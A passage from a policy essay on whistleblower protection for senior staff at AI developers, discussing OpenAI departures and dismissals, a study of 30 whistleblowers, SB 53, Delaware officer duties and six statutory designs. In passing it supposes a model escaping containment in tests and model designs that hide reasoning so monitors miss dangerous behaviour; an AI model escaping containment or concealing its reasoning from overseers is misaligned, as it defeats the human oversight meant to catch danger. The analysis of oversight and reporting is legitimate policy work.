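But resignation is a poor substitute for reporting. Suppose the vice president for safety in the earlier example had resigned when her chief executive ignored her. The company's engineers would have kept using the model that escaped its containment, and she would no longer have seen the test results. Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI. After the leaders of its Superalignment team left, the company closed the team and moved the work into other groups. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. A company that loses its most worried employees may become less safe, even if they all find good jobs.

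Leike's complaints were also hard for a company to punish, because he described OpenAI's priorities and his team's resources without publishing a test result or a design. A senior employee who knows about a specific danger usually has to reveal something confidential to prove it, and her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves. Even if she found another job as easily as Leike did, her old employer could still sue her.

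Resignation works best for people who are already famous in the field, such as researchers who can take their reputations to a competitor. A developer's finance chief or general counsel is less well known, and another company may not want an officer known for reporting a previous employer.

### A vice president's dismissal

Beiermeister was vice president of product policy at OpenAI, where her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people could use its products. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer sexual content to adults. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she told colleagues she opposed the plan. Sayidali et al. add that she raised concerns about child safety.

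In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", after she had taken a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and that she had made valuable contributions. An advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

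Nobody can tell from these accounts who is right. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an ordinary complaint about her conduct that happened to arrive in the same months. The case does show that a vice president with access to colleagues at the top can lose her job as quickly as anyone else.

A statute might not have protected her objections, regardless of her seniority, because a company can legally offer sexual content to adults and the harms she feared fell far short of the mass casualties that SB 53 requires for protection. She would have had a better claim under section 1102.5 if she had reasonably believed that the launch would violate a law protecting children.

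Sayidali and colleagues think that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation. That seems too pessimistic when a statute applies. If she had made a protected disclosure and shown that it contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway. A court could have examined that complaint and compared her treatment with that of other managers facing similar accusations. If the complaint was genuine and serious, the company should have won. Without a lawsuit, the public has only two contradictory statements.

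### Wealth that the employer controls

Kokotajlo had much less power than any of these people, but his case is the best known because of what he stood to lose. He worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting. When he resigned in April 2024, he put the shares he had already earned at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have permanently banned him from criticising the company.

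According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo revealed on 11 May that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the shares were worth between $1.7 million and $2 million. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, which also forbade people to mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman said that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

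Kokotajlo kept both his shares and his freedom to criticise, although no whistleblower statute protected him. Publicity arguably protected him as a law would have, but he had to accept the loss of most of his family's wealth before he knew that anyone would take his side, and very few people did the same. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Some of them presumably had nothing critical to say, but the secrecy makes it impossible to know how many.

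His case also weakens the argument from wealth. An employee can be a millionaire on paper and still depend on her employer for nearly all of that wealth. Senior staff generally hold more shares than researchers, so the company may be able to threaten them with a larger loss. The threat is less serious for an executive who has already sold enough shares to live on for the rest of her life. A legislature can't easily use rank to identify who is vulnerable to this threat, since a recently hired vice president may have sold nothing and an early engineer may have sold a great deal.

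OpenAI later promised to release former staff from their agreements not to criticise it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. This exception probably matters most to senior people, because an executive who negotiates her departure is more likely to have asked for that protection. If she had received it, she would still have been barred from criticising OpenAI after the researchers were free to speak.

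### Researchers who reached the board

Some junior staff have also had access to directors. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, took concerns about OpenAI's security to the board. The company dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says the company told him that he was dismissed rather than warned because of his security memo. If that is accurate, his access to the board increased his risk of dismissal.

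The latest dispute is more complicated. In the summer of 2026, Balesni, Korbak and Wang worried that new model designs would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to use such designs, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

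In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their phones. The company suspected them of telling Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, about its model designs. Some had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They say their outside conversations took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite",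 according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, without details, and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a thezvi commentary sympathetic to the researchers, concedes that OpenAI may have legal and practical reasons for not publishing its evidence. That is fair, since an employer that has caught someone leaking trade secrets might damage itself further by explaining exactly what leaked.

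By the researchers' account, talking to directors and executives did not save their jobs, while OpenAI says those conversations were irrelevant because it dismissed the researchers for something else. Neither account suggests that access to a director protects an employee's job. A director can sympathize with a warning and still leave the decision about the employee to management, as boards normally do with personnel matters. The board itself hires and dismisses the chief executive and few other employees, so even an officer with friends on the board can't count on it to intervene.

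Korbak also said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whichever account is true, because people who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can't tell whether raising concerns would put their own at risk.

In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a California state court. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* summarises his claim that the company dismissed him for repeatedly warning about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok. These are only allegations so far, but a judge may get to examine the evidence.

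### Thirty notable whistleblowers

There are too few AI cases to show how often senior people suffer for reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 other industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 pieces of information about it.

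Most of the whistleblowers were well established. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. At least 27 of the 30 worked for the organisation they accused, and roughly 80 percent of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least a third of all 30 were executives.

Beri and Baker give their results as ranges because some facts were unclear. For example, at least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and another three may have.

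| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The published results do not break down retaliation by rank. However, about 22 of the 30 people in the sample were mid-level employees or executives. Even if all eight others suffered retaliation, at least about nine of the 17 confirmed victims must have come from this more senior group, so being well established did not reliably protect people. We can't calculate a similar minimum for executives alone. About ten of the 30 were executives, so all 17 victims could have been among the other 20.

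These percentages are not rates of retaliation among whistleblowers in general, because the sample came from lists of famous cases. Suppose 1,000 executives warn their companies about a danger, and the companies punish 50 of them. Journalists write about 40 of those 50 and ten of the other 950. Of the executives in the news stories, 80 percent suffered retaliation, but the true rate is 5 percent. Fame could also distort the results in the opposite direction. Erin Brockovich, who is in the sample, built a career on her case against a gas and electricity company, which an unknown whistleblower could hardly do.

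Executives may also be common in the sample because newspapers find them interesting. Beri and Baker suggest another reason, that executives have the most access to information. Both could be true, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Of the groups missing from the study, people who stayed silent would be the most useful to include, because a legislature wants to know how many executives would report a danger only if the law protected them. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent of the people in the sample, all of whom spoke up anyway. People who stayed silent were presumably at least as afraid.

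The study offers some indirect evidence about internal access. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisations, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. Many seem to have found that internal reporting wasn't enough. But if a board fixes a problem as soon as a vice president mentions it, her warning never becomes a notable case, so the sample makes internal warnings look less effective than they are.

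### Company policies and private contracts

A developer can promise its staff protection without waiting for legislation. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. The company also has an anonymous hotline. AIWI describes the policy as one for employees. That should include officers, but an outside director could not safely assume she is covered.

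AIWI's preliminary review found that the company's ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It also found no clear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly points out that reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company against them.

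This conflict of interest is worse for senior staff. The company's lawyers can investigate an engineer's complaint about a team leader without much personal risk. But when a vice president complains about the chief executive, they must investigate the person who runs the company, and the general counsel may have advised on the decision in question. The protection is therefore least reliable for the reports that only senior people are likely to make. Federal officials whose own agencies now rule on their complaints face a similar problem.

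Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, it had shared details and committed to publishing, but in January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published a policy in full. Anthropic has said it will not enforce non-disparagement agreements when employees raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic full marks on this subject in its AI Safety Index ratings. OpenAI and Google each scored seven out of ten, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. The scores reflect what companies have disclosed, so they don't prove how well or badly a company treats whistleblowers.

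Internal policies are still worth having because they can bring a problem to the board before anyone needs a lawyer, which most whistleblowers prefer. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the press. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argues that good internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early. But a company can rewrite its policy, and an employee may have no way to enforce it if the company ignores it.

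Senior staff can also negotiate their own contracts, which most engineers can't do. A vice president could ask for a large severance payment, or for a clause that lets the company dismiss her only for listed reasons. Either would make it more expensive to punish her, and the company would pay rather than the public.

A senior employee who relies on her contract for protection has to negotiate it when she joins, before she knows of any danger, and a candidate who asks for the right to report her future employer to the state attorney general may not get the job. The grounds for dismissal listed in a contract usually include serious misconduct, so the company could call her disclosure a breach of confidence and refuse to pay. A contract also doesn't place the heavier burden of proof in section 1102.6 and SB 53 on the employer, unless the company has agreed to it.

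Companies can also use contracts to restrict what senior staff say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical book about the company. Facebook relied on an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book, and the restriction was still in force in late 2025. An individual employee usually can't override such clauses, but a legislature can do so for protected reports, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for arbitration.

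### Information, means and shared decisions

Lawmakers protect whistleblowers both to help people who need protection and to get information to someone who can act on it. The argument that senior staff are wealthy enough to do without protection is based only on the first purpose. For the second, what a person knows matters more than how rich she is.

Senior staff can often report things that nobody below them knows. An engineer may know that a model failed a containment test, but only the people at the launch meeting know whether the chief executive saw the result, what the safety team advised and why the company went ahead. A regulator with only the engineer's evidence may conclude that the failure was a mistake the company would have corrected. Engineers can still be better witnesses on technical matters, because executives often see only a summary of the tests. The two kinds of evidence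 are most useful together, which is a reason to protect both engineers and senior staff.

Greater means do reduce the need for a statute. If a wealthy executive would report a danger whatever the consequences, protecting her adds nothing to what the public learns, but excluding her doesn't benefit the public either. The decision should therefore depend on the executives who would speak only if protected. Kokotajlo's case suggests that some people would speak only if protected, since he was the only person known to have refused an agreement that hundreds may have signed, but it doesn't show how many of them are executives.

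Another objection is that senior people share responsibility for the decisions they report. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing. The figure for senior staff at AI developers could easily be higher, since approving risky decisions is part of their work. Even a head of safety has to protect the company's interests. During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, a more junior colleague, worried that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, but someone in Glaese's position may later have to answer for the limits she set on access.

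A senior employee should not escape blame for her own conduct by reporting it first, and protection against retaliation doesn't have to let her. Suppose a vice president and two other executives approve the release of a model that they know failed a safety test. The vice president regrets it and writes to the attorney general, and the company dismisses her for approving the release. If the company also dismisses the other two, it has good evidence for the same-decision defence, which is that it would have dismissed her even without the letter, but if it promotes them, she has good evidence that the letter was the real reason.

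The law could protect a senior whistleblower without giving her immunity from prosecution or from a lawsuit by someone the model harmed. An executive who alone approved the release is a harder case, because the company would have no comparable colleague. A court might then have to decide whether the company would have forgiven her decision if she had kept quiet.

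## Must a developer be free to dismiss senior staff who disclose?

A developer may have good reasons to want senior staff left out of a whistleblower law, even if they need legal protection. A chief executive has to run the company through a small group of people, and a law that makes them hard to remove could affect decisions unrelated to safety. Transformer, in an article that broadly favours whistleblowing, accepts that executives "rightly fear" making their companies unmanageable.

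### Trust

An engineer who has fallen out with the chief executive may never have to speak to him, but a head of safety may see him every day. She relies on him to tell her the company's plans, and he relies on her for test results. If he thinks she will take their disagreements to the government, he will probably start to avoid her, and a court that orders him to take her back can't restore his confidence in her.

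OpenAI made a version of this argument about the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". The company had already accused the three of "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. None of the three was an executive, and the argument should be stronger for executives.

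But "trust" can mean different things. A company needs to trust its staff not to sell its designs to a rival or lie to their colleagues. It may also want to trust them not to tell outsiders about a danger, but whistleblower laws exist to override that wish.

It is hard to tell which kind of trust OpenAI had lost. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets, and called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account in Hindustan Times, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.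 OpenAI replied that the access itself was not the problem. It also told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

A court that heard evidence about what each person did could separate these reasons. If an employee had read an executive's email out of curiosity, the company could probably prove that it would have dismissed her even without the disclosure. If all she did was send a protected letter to the attorney general, lost trust should not be a defence, because almost any executive would lose trust in someone who had reported him.

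Courts can't restore a working relationship, but that only affects which remedy they should order. When the two sides can no longer work together, American judges can usually award money instead of reinstatement. A developer can then part with its vice president for safety and compensate her for the unlawful dismissal.

Trust is a better argument against some of the temporary orders available under SB 53. A developer could fairly complain if a judge made it keep a hostile chief scientist in its launch meetings until a trial that might be a year away. The complaint would be stronger if the employee were the chief executive, since the board would have to let someone it had decided to remove keep running the company. Judges should hesitate to make such orders for the most senior posts, but those employees can still claim damages.

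### Control and mandate

Someone has to decide what a developer builds, and whoever is responsible for the result needs to be able to replace people who resist those decisions. A chief executive who wants to release a model in June will struggle if his vice president for products keeps finding reasons to wait until September.

The US government gave a similar reason for making senior policy posts at will. Kupor, OPM's director, said staff could disagree with the President's priorities but not "actively thwart or undermine" them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*.

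Kupor's distinction between disagreeing and obstructing is sensible, but it does little to justify excluding senior staff from whistleblower law. Suppose the vice president for products opposes the June release. If she quietly tells her engineers to work slowly, the company should be able to dismiss her. If she prepares the release on time and also tells the attorney general that the model failed a safety test, she has not obstructed anything. The attorney general might stop the release, but only with powers the law already gives that office.

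A whistleblower law may even improve a chief executive's control. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that companies tend to improve their internal reporting channels when a country passes such a law, so their leaders hear about problems sooner. Koch campaigns for these laws, but his claim is plausible, because a company that can't lawfully silence a complaint has more reason to deal with it early.

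The control argument justifies letting a company replace senior staff over strategy, poor results or a refusal to follow lawful instructions. Whistleblower statutes already allow this, but they make it riskier to replace someone who has recently made a disclosure, so some boards will wait longer than they should.

In government, the argument for control depends heavily on elections. Companies have a rough equivalent, since shareholders elect the board, which appoints a chief executive to carry out a plan.

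However, shareholders vote in proportion to their investment, and the people an escaped model could hurt have no vote unless they own shares. Shareholders' right to risk their own money doesn't entitle them to consent to a risk of death on behalf of strangers. Elected officials have a much better claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. California's attorney general is elected, so a vice president who writes to that office is informing someone with a public mandate.

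OpenAI and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, which complicates the comparison. Their directors must balance the owners' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A chief executive could argue that the public purpose gives him something like a mandate. If the company exists to make advanced AI benefit humanity, someone who resists its strategy might be harming that purpose as well as its profits.

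But humanity did not choose the chief executive and can't remove him. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike the required balance. A public purpose also supports disclosure at least as well as it supports control, because an officer who reports a danger to the public can say she is serving the same purpose. The mandate argument therefore supports giving a developer some authority over its commercial strategy, but not the authority to keep a danger from the government.

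### Candour and secrets

Executives need to be able to say foolish or alarming things to each other. Someone who asks "What if we skipped the test?" may only want a colleague to explain why that would be a mistake. If anyone in the room might report the remark, people will say less, and the chief executive may stop inviting the head of safety. This would be bad for safety as well as for the company, since the head of safety would learn about risky plans too late to change them.

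The law would rarely protect a report of such a remark, because an idea that nobody has adopted is poor evidence of a danger. Candour may also suffer without protection, because a head of safety who can be dismissed for telling the chief executive that his favourite model is dangerous may keep quiet in the meeting too. It is hard to know which effect is larger. But the head of safety is the person most likely to be excluded from meetings, and she is the senior employee whom SB 53 protects most clearly. California has therefore already accepted the main risk to candour, and protecting a finance chief or a vice president for products would probably add little to it.

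Secrecy is a more serious concern. A chief scientist may know how the company's best model works, where its security is weakest and what the lawyers have said about both. According to Hindustan Times, the investigation that led to OpenAI's dismissals followed a news report on 1 September 2026 about its Astra model. The report said the model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Greenblatt, like the three researchers, denies being the source. A developer can reasonably fear that a single leaked design detail will help its competitors.

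Gantt, a Harvard law student who favours the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, accepts that legislators must balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a model. A detailed report of such a lapse could also help a thief, and a report from the head of security would probably help more than one from a junior engineer.

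The damage depends mainly on what she reveals and whom she tells. She could warn the attorney general that several former employees can still copy the model, but leave out how they would do it. Developers already withhold some details in a similar way when they let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but it excludes some categories of information, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models).

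Sometimes the danger lies in the design itself. The OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures that would hide a model's reasoning, and an official could hardly assess that worry without learning something about the architecture. The company shouldn't be the only one to decide what the official needs to know. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assess its safety systems in a pilot, METR said that the company redacted some of the findings it could share. The redactions may have been justified, but a company that can withhold damaging results by calling them secret has a reason to do so too often.

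The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit how much detail a whistleblower may reveal, and to protect a confidential report to an official more readily than a leak to a newspaper. The government also has a duty to store such reports securely, because a state office may be easier to hack than a frontier developer. Disclosing legal advice needs tighter limits, since a company that couldn't trust its lawyers might stop asking them whether its plans were legal. But these limits should apply to anyone who holds the secret, because a junior engineer with access to a model's full design can do more damage than a vice president who has never seen it.

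### Misuse by executives who expect to lose their jobs

An executive could also use a disclosure to protect her job or raise her severance pay. Suppose a vice president for products has missed her targets for a year and learns that the chief executive will decide in a few days whether to keep her. Two days before the decision, she writes to the attorney general about a worrying test result that is six months old. If the company then dismisses her, the timing will help her show that the letter contributed to her dismissal, and the company will have to meet the higher standard of proof.

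Seniority makes this problem worse in two ways. Companies often judge executives by results and impressions rather than regular written reviews, so a company that honestly says its chief executive had lost confidence in a senior colleague may have little on paper to support it. Executives also have more money at stake. If a dismissed executive's lost pay and shares are worth $5 million, a weak claim with a one-in-five chance of success has an expected cost to the company of $1 million. If a trial would cost another $1 million in legal fees, the company would save money on average by settling for anything under $2 million.

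The law already has some defences against this. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so an old result would not be enough if she knew that engineers had since fixed the problem. The company can also rely on evidence from before Wednesday, such as her missed targets and the plan for Friday's meeting. Bio-Rad argued at trial that its general counsel had written his memo to save his job. The jury did not accept this, but could have with better evidence.

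Her motive also has little bearing on whether the model is dangerous. If the result is genuine and nobody has dealt with it, the attorney general needs to know, even if she wrote only to save herself.

Excluding executives from whistleblower protection would not take away their leverage. An unprotected executive could still hint that she might talk to the press, and the company could offer her a large severance payment for her silence. She has less leverage once she has reported to the attorney general, because she can no longer demand payment for not reporting. A statute also reduces her leverage if it makes promises of silence unenforceable, as SB 53 does by forbidding contracts that stop covered employees from reporting.

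Even so, some developers will pay to settle weak claims, and some will keep mediocre executives for longer than they should. These problems are likely to be more serious with senior staff than with engineers. A company can reduce them by recording its concerns about an executive when they arise, which is a small burden for an employer that pays her millions of dollars.

### Responsibility and the duties of officers

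On one view, the law shouldn't reward powerful people for reporting problems they had a duty to solve. A junior employee reports a danger because she can't fix it herself, but a chief executive may be able to stop a model with a single instruction. It would be strange for him to leave it running and write to the attorney general instead.

This argument is convincing for a founder who controls the company, but most senior staff control only part of a decision. A head of safety may only be able to recommend that the company stop using a model, and the board can outvote a chief executive.

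Under company law, officers are fiduciaries, which means they must act for the company's benefit rather than their own. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to profit at the company's expense or act in bad faith. It also requires them to keep the company's confidential information secret and not use it for their own purposes. A developer could argue that someone who has accepted these duties should not take the company's problems to the government.

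However, an officer owes her loyalty to the company, not to its chief executive. Delaware courts treat an officer who knowingly makes the company break the law as disloyal, even if the company profits. American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also has exceptions to the duty of confidentiality. It traditionally lets an agent reveal that her employer is committing or about to commit a crime, and sometimes lets her reveal a secret to protect someone else's more important interest. It is unclear how far the second exception covers dangers that don't involve breaking the law, so an officer who relied on it would take a considerable risk.

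Officers must also pass warnings on to people above them. The main authority is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). David Fairhurst ran human resources for McDonald's from 2015 until it dismissed him for cause in 2019. His job included providing a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*.

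Shareholders sued Fairhurst on the company's behalf, alleging that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. They said human resources staff had ignored complaints and employees were afraid to make them. Workers had also given very public warnings. They filed coordinated complaints with the federal agency that enforces discrimination law and then walked out in 30 cities, and a second round of complaints led to a strike in ten. The shareholders said Fairhurst had not reported the problem to the board.

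Fairhurst argued that only directors have a duty of oversight, the duty to watch for misconduct inside the company. In January 2023 the court rejected this and let the claim proceed. It reasoned that a board may meet only six to ten times a year and depends on officers for most of what it knows. Officers work there every day, so the court considered them "optimally positioned" to notice "red flags."

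An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring important information to her and to the board. When she sees a red flag in her own area, she must deal with it or report it to a more senior officer or the board. She usually has no such duty outside her area, but she can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. A court will hold her liable only if she acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a red flag, and not if she was merely careless.

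On 1 March 2023, the same judge dismissed the shareholders' whole case, including the claim against Fairhurst. The board normally decides whether a company sues, and the shareholders had not shown a good enough reason to bypass it. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) notes that the dismissal raises questions about the January opinion's weight as precedent. The duty itself will probably last, because Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) calls the January opinion a clarification of earlier law.

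The court's definition of a red flag includes information that is material to an officer's duties, or that a senior officer or the board would want to have, even if no law was broken. A test in which a model escapes its containment would almost certainly qualify. If the vice president for safety is an officer and the chief executive ignores her warning, she should probably tell the board.

An officer's duty to report upward stops at the board. It does not require her to tell a regulator or permit her to reveal the company's secrets to one. Other laws may require a report to the government, as SB 53 does for critical safety incidents, but that duty falls on the company. An officer who reports to the board has done what the McDonald's decision requires, even if the board ignores her. If she then writes to the attorney general, she needs a whistleblower statute to protect her.

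The decision weakens the case for excluding officers from protection, though it does not extend to reports made to regulators. If an exclusion also covered internal reports, an officer could be sued for consciously hiding a red flag from the board, but could also be fired for reporting it and have no whistleblower claim. A legislature that expects officers to report warnings to the board should at least protect them when they do.

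A similar question has come up in the federal government, where courts have required some employees whose job is to report wrongdoing to prove "actual retaliation". This is harder than showing that the disclosure was a contributing factor. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden have proposed a bill that would apply the ordinary contributing-factor test to these employees, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The senators evidently think a duty to report should not weaken an employee's protection.

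### Policy arguments and concealed dangers

Some senior staff who go to the government have simply lost an argument about a lawful policy, and a company should be able to replace them if they can't accept the result. A report of a specific danger is different, as it is under section 2302, and the difference is greater if someone has concealed the danger.

A disclosure about AI safety can easily be both a report of a concealed danger and the continuation of a policy dispute. Suppose a chief scientist opposes a new model design because the model would no longer write out its reasoning in a form that people can check. The chief executive chooses the design anyway because it is faster. So far this is a dispute about policy. The chief scientist then runs tests and finds that the company's monitoring now misses half of the dangerous behaviour it used to catch. The chief executive leaves this result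 out of his report to the board. If she tells the attorney general about the tests, she is reporting a concealed danger and also continuing a dispute she lost, and the chief executive may sincerely believe she is only continuing the dispute.

In another company, nobody hides anything from the board. The head of safety estimates a 2 percent chance that a new model will help an amateur make a biological weapon within a year, and she asks for a three-month delay to run more tests. A colleague puts the chance at 0.1 percent. The directors hear both, accept the lower estimate in good faith and release the model. The people whom the weapon could kill know nothing about either estimate, and a reasonable official would want to hear about a 2 percent risk of that kind.

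If a statute protected only reports of dangers hidden from the board, the directors could remove her protection by recording the risk in their minutes and accepting it. If it protected every complaint about safety, a developer would risk a lawsuit whenever it replaced a head of safety whom it had once overruled. It would be better to base protection on the contents of her letter. Her estimate and the tests behind it are evidence of a specific danger, but her opinion that the company should have waited three months is not. The company could still argue that 2 percent was far too high, and a court would have to decide whether an expert with her test results could reasonably have believed that figure. The colleague's lower estimate would help the company, but it would not prove her belief unreasonable, because two competent experts can disagree by a factor of twenty about a risk that nobody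 has measured.

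## How could a statute cover senior staff and leave the company manageable?

A developer can still replace a senior employee after overruling her if the statute protects the evidence in her letter but not her opinion of the company's strategy. The legislature must also decide which senior staff to cover and what they can win in court.

### Six designs and four cases

A statute for AI developers could treat rank in at least six ways:

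1. It has no seniority exclusion. It covers employees and officers of every rank and names directors, as the EU's rules do.
2. It excludes only the chief executive and directors.
3. It excludes every post that influences the company's policy.
4. It protects only people with safety functions, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risks.
5. It protects senior staff only when they report to a public authority, and other staff when they report internally as well.
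6. It covers everyone, but people in the top posts receive money in place of reinstatement, which means getting their jobs back.

Suppose the six statutes are otherwise the same. They protect reports, made with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. The report may go to an authority or to someone inside the company with power to act, but not to the press. The contributing-factor test and the same-decision defence apply.

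The table shows whether each design would protect four hypothetical senior staff who make disclosures. A chief scientist tells the state attorney general that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though the company has broken no law. A vice president for products tells a newspaper that the company's lawful plan to sell companion chatbots is cynical. A general counsel sends the attorney general a memo containing her confidential legal advice to the board. A finance chief learns that she will lose her job next week, then writes to the attorney general about a danger.

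| Design | Chief scientist | Vice president for products | General counsel | Finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No seniority exclusion | Yes | No | Only as far as the rules for lawyers allow | Yes, unless the company proves it would have dismissed her anyway |
| 2. Excludes chief executive and directors | Yes, unless she sits on the board | No | As in design 1, unless she sits on the board | As in design 1, unless she sits on the board |
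| 3. Excludes policy-influencing posts | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Protects safety functions only | Only if her job includes safety | No | Only if her job includes safety, and then as in design 1 | Probably not |
| 5. Protects senior staff for reports to authorities | Yes, but not for warning the chief executive first | No | As in design 1 | As in design 1 |
| 6. Covers everyone, with money at the top | Yes, but she may not get her job back | No | As in design 1, but for money only | As in design 1, but for money only |

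The vice president for products loses her claim under every design, because her complaint is about a lawful plan and she took it to a newspaper. A developer therefore doesn't need a seniority exclusion to dismiss an executive who campaigns against its products. Whether the general counsel is protected depends mostly on the rules for lawyers, which a separate clause can address. The designs differ most in how they treat the chief scientist and the finance chief.

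Excluding policy-influencing posts would serve the public worst. A chief scientist helps decide what the company builds, so she would have no claim even if she had reported that a model could kill many people. The company would avoid both weak lawsuits from executives who were about to lose their jobs anyway and lawsuits it deserved to lose. The category is also hard to limit, as the dispute over Schedule Policy/Career shows, and a company deciding which of its own staff belong in it would have a reason to read it broadly.

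If a statute protected only staff in safety functions, the chief scientist's protection would depend on her job description, which the company writes. A finance chief who reported a danger would probably have no claim, even if the danger was real and nobody else had reported it.

The second design leaves out far fewer people, but when a board overrules its chief executive, she may be the best witness to what the directors knew. The exclusion could also catch people with two roles, such as Ilya Sutskever when he was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. A legislature that chose this design should exclude such people only as directors, so that they could still sue if the company dismissed them from their other role.

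The fifth design has some support as a way to keep secrets safe. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if developers fear for their trade secrets, a statute could protect only reports to a designated government office that can store them securely. Bullock and Arnold add that such an office would reassure whistleblowers that someone would use their information. The office is a good idea, but making it the only protected route for senior staff would, like the manager rule, give them a reason to report outside the company before warning the chief executive.

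### Money in place of the job

The sixth design deals with the argument about trust. If the chief scientist won, the company would have to pay her but wouldn't have to reinstate her. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is less flexible as written, because relief for a successful whistleblower "shall include" reinstatement. Some courts have awarded money instead under similar wording in Sarbanes-Oxley, but a clause explicitly allowing this would remove the doubt.

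A rich developer might willingly make the payment to get rid of a troublesome head of safety. That is a weakness, although the company can't undo the disclosure once the attorney general has read the letter. The payment has to be large enough to deter retaliation, which is one reason the treatment of shares matters so much.

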